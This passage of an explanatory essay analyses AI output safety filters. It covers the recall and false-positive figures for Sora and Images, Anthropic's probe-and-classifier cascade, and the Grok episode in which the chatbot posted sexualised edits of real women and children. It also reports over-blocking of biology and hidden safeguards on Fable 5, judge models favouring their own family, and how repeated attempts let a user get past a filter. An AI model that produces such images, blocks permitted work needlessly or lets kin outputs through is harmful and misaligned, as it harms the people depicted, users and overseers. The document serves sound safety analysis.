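| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The first column is recall, and the second is 100% minus the false positive rate. For self-harm, the checks missed 0.3% of unsafe videos but blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. For extremism, they missed 3.2% and blocked 0.9%. OpenAI may have decided that missing a self-harm video does more harm, or harmless videos on that subject may be harder to distinguish from unsafe ones.

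If 1% of 100,000 generated videos contained forbidden violence, checks with these rates would block 951 of the 1,000 violating videos and 2,970 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 24% of the blocked videos would break the rules. The real share was probably higher, because the harmless test videos came from prompts meant to cause trouble, and ordinary requests are easier to judge.

The table also describes only the output checks. If the prompt check stopped 80% of violent requests, and its mistakes were independent of the output checks' mistakes, about 1% of those requests would have produced a video that reached the user. If both stages tended to miss the same requests, the share could be as high as 4.9%.

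OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system, again with prompts designed to produce violations. The model has two versions, Sunburst and Flare.

| | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

Neither new version showed significantly fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0. The 1.09% understates the filter's miss rate, because most of the prompts led to a safe image that the filter had no reason to block. If every blocked attempt would otherwise have produced an unsafe image, the system stopped about 95% of unsafe images, much like Sora's checks on violence. For images that help with crime and other wrongdoing, Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 2.86% of prompts and blocked 10.2%, so by the same calculation it stopped only 78%.

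Some of these results depend on very few prompts. Sunburst showed no unsafe images in the extremism category, but the published percentages fit a set of 39 prompts. A system that failed 7% of the time would still have a 6% chance of a perfect score on 39 prompts.

The newer card also leaves out how often the system blocked harmless requests, which the Sora card reported. Without that rate, we can't tell whether a lower share of unsafe images came from better judgement or more refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools, so wrongly blocking even one image in a thousand would mean about 4 million mistakes a week.

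Outside tests of other companies' generators give much worse results. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro produced safe results 52% of the time on one benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. The prompts and grading differ from OpenAI's, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. Nano Banana Pro tended to change requests to make the images milder, whereas Seedream either blocked requests or let them through, sometimes with highly toxic results. A generator that tones down its images leaves fewer violations for the filter to catch, but users may not realise that it changed their requests.

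### Judging text as a model writes it

A chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time, so a filter that waited for the full answer would delay everything the user reads. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check answers as the model produces them. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. The main published versions detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

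*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage cascade. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the activations of the model writing the answer, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The model already computes these, so the probe adds almost no computation. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

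If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the prompt and the answer so far to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the answer stops there.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe could then score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the answer became dangerous, which a judge of live video would also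 need to do.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording a system's verdicts without acting on them. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 500. The table compares this system with earlier designs.

| Design | Queries refused | Computation compared with the previous generation |
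|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks on prompt and answer | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design refuses slightly more queries than the cascade before it but needs only an eighth of the computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, compared with 23.7% for the first published version, which refused 0.38% of queries.

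Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Almost all queries are harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. But precision could be almost anything. If 100 of a million queries were requests for help with weapons and the system refused them all, 400 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes.

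A low refusal rate also depends on how cautious the company chooses to be. When Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. This follows the rule that thresholds should reflect the harm done by each kind of error, since even a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon can outweigh many wrongful refusals. Anthropic also made each wrongful block less harmful by passing blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

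*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new filter still catches the requests that worry Anthropic, as the company says it generally does, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Those blocks mainly affected people with questions about biology and health. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered. An average refusal rate over all users would hide this uneven effect.

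To narrow the filter, Anthropic had to rewrite the constitution, create new training data and retrain the classifier, which took several weeks. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-safeguard models don't need retraining when the policy changes, because they read it each time they judge something. A developer could add an exception for questions about blood tests and try it the same day. These models read only text, so to check a video they would need a transcript and a description of the images. They are also slower than a probe. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computation in some of its launches.

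### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In the last days of December 2025, many X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or see-through clothes. Grok made the images and posted them publicly under the original photographs. Some of the images showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of Grok's public images. It didn't examine the prompts, so its total doesn't separate edited photographs of real people from invented images.

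On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. This meant fewer people could make images this way and made those users easier to identify, but it didn't check the images themselves. About a week later, X said it had added technical measures to stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. By then, governments had begun to act, and Ofcom had opened an investigation into X.

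A better nudity detector would not have been enough to prevent this. Most platforms allow a picture of an adult in a bikini, so a filter that checked only the finished image could correctly pass it. The violation was that the woman hadn't agreed to the edit. To detect that, a filter has to compare the finished image with the uploaded photograph and the prompt, and the company needs a rule against such edits. Sora's launch rules avoided much of the problem by restricting photographs of people and requiring consent.

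Outsiders could estimate the scale only because Grok posted its images in public. If the same users had made them in a private app, researchers would have had nothing to sample, and many of the women might never have found out.

### How the job differs from platform moderation

An output filter receives the user's prompt, which gives it useful information that a platform lacks. A request for a "realistic news clip of a bomb at my local station" reveals more about the user's purpose than the finished video would. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that read the prompt and answer together cut successful attempts to get around it by more than half. But the filter can't predict what the user will do with the result, so platform moderators still have to judge the caption when the video is posted. A fake explosion that is harmless in a short film becomes dangerous in a feed if the caption says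 it happened this morning. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive videos for this reason, and relies partly on watermarks and data about a video's origin.

A platform often leaves a doubtful video up while it waits for a reviewer, but a video generator can hold a video back until the checks finish, so nobody sees a violation in the meantime. A few extra seconds matter little if the video took a minute to make. They matter more for text or live speech, where the filter has to judge each part before the rest is generated.

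Hash banks are of little use for checking output because a new image matches nothing in them. They can still catch known material that a user uploads for editing. For new images of child sexual abuse, companies need classifiers, and OpenAI released one to vetted organisations in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) repeats OpenAI's estimate that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than the company's previous tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would nearly double precision, the share of flags that are correct. At fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

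The classifier does not work equally well for all children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that its main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Images the classifier misses may never be found unless they have a matching hash or a user reports them. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing these figures, which other makers of such classifiers have not done.

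On a public platform, viewers report some of what the software misses. Sora had a public feed and a way to report videos, but most images and answers from a chatbot reach only the person who asked for them. Someone who wanted a forbidden image won't report that the filter failed. The company running the chatbot can find such failures only by checking a sample of output, so reviewers or another model must look at things users thought were private. Violations are also rare, so the sample has to be large.

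Wrongful refusals are hard to count too. Someone who uploads a video can appeal its removal, but a chatbot user who gets a refusal usually rewords the request or gives up. The harm from one mistake is often small because the user has lost no audience or income, but rewording doesn't help someone whose whole subject is blocked. Users can't complain if they don't know a filter has intervened. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

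Companies could add a button to dispute a refusal and have people review a random sample of the disputes. For professionals, verifying the user may work better than reviewing each request. Anthropic now has a programme that loosens biology safeguards for verified life scientists. As it did in December 2025, Anthropic could also run a proposed filter without letting it act. Reviewers could then label the requests the filter would have refused, which would measure its precision before it blocked any answers.

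### Why repeated attempts matter

Someone who wants a forbidden image needs the filter to fail only once. If the filter misses a violation with probability m on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

This formula gave the 64% chance of getting at least one of 50 altered copies past a judge that catches 98% of them.

| Chance of a miss on each attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
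|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9%, as in Sora's test on violence | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Real attempts aren't fully independent. Suppose the filter always blocks half of all forbidden requests and misses the other half 4% of the time. The average miss rate is still 2%, but a user who repeats one request 50 times now has a 44% chance of success. If 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeating the same request doesn't help. But an image generator makes a different picture each time, and users learn from refusals which words to change. The 64% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on a determined user's chance of success.

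A company can lower the chance that a user eventually gets past the filter by improving the filter or by limiting the number of attempts. Limiting attempts is often easier. If the company closes an account after three blocked attempts, a user with a 2% chance of success each time has about a 6% chance of succeeding before losing the account. When someone tries to find child abuse material in ChatGPT, OpenAI now removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the account for 24 hours, with longer restrictions or closure for repeated violations. Even without closure, the 24-hour pauses alone would spread 50 detected attempts over seven weeks. People can open new accounts, so the limit works only if creating one takes some effort.

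Like strikes on a video platform, this limit can punish innocent users. At the 3% rate of wrongful blocks in Sora's test on violence, someone who makes 100 harmless action scenes has a 58% chance of at least three such blocks, if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 2 in 100,000. Closing accounts automatically is therefore reasonable only where wrongful blocks are very rare. Elsewhere, a person should review the blocked requests first.

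### Is a model too lenient with its own family?

Companies often check their models with other models they built. The classifier that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's monitor checks images from OpenAI's generator. A judge from the same family might have learned the same mistaken idea of what is harmless, or might favour writing that resembles its own.

There is good evidence of such favouritism when models grade quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models scoring summaries of news articles tended to rate their own above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the favouritism grew with that ability. The models tested are now old, and the finding may not carry over to safety filters, because slightly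 overrating a summary is very different from letting weapon instructions through.

Shared mistakes are probably a bigger danger for an output filter than favouritism. Comparing errors across models, Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate the accuracy of other models from the same developer. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Similarly, if a chatbot treats a dangerous request as ordinary chemistry, a judge with the same training may do so too.

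Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that a company can reduce this overlap without using another developer's model. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. All of these components came from Anthropic. Reading the activations of the model that wrote the answer apparently provided information that the text alone didn't. But the study included no judge from another developer, so it can't show whether one would have caught more.

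Researchers could test for leniency directly by giving the same requests to two generators from different developers and having people label the outputs without knowing their source. A judge from each developer would then check all the outputs. If each judge missed more of its own family's violations than the other judge did, that would be evidence of leniency. Comparing each judge's miss rate on the two sets of outputs would not be enough, because one generator's violations may be harder to spot. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 15% would take several hundred violating outputs from each generator, which a large company could collect using the prompts it already has for safety testing.
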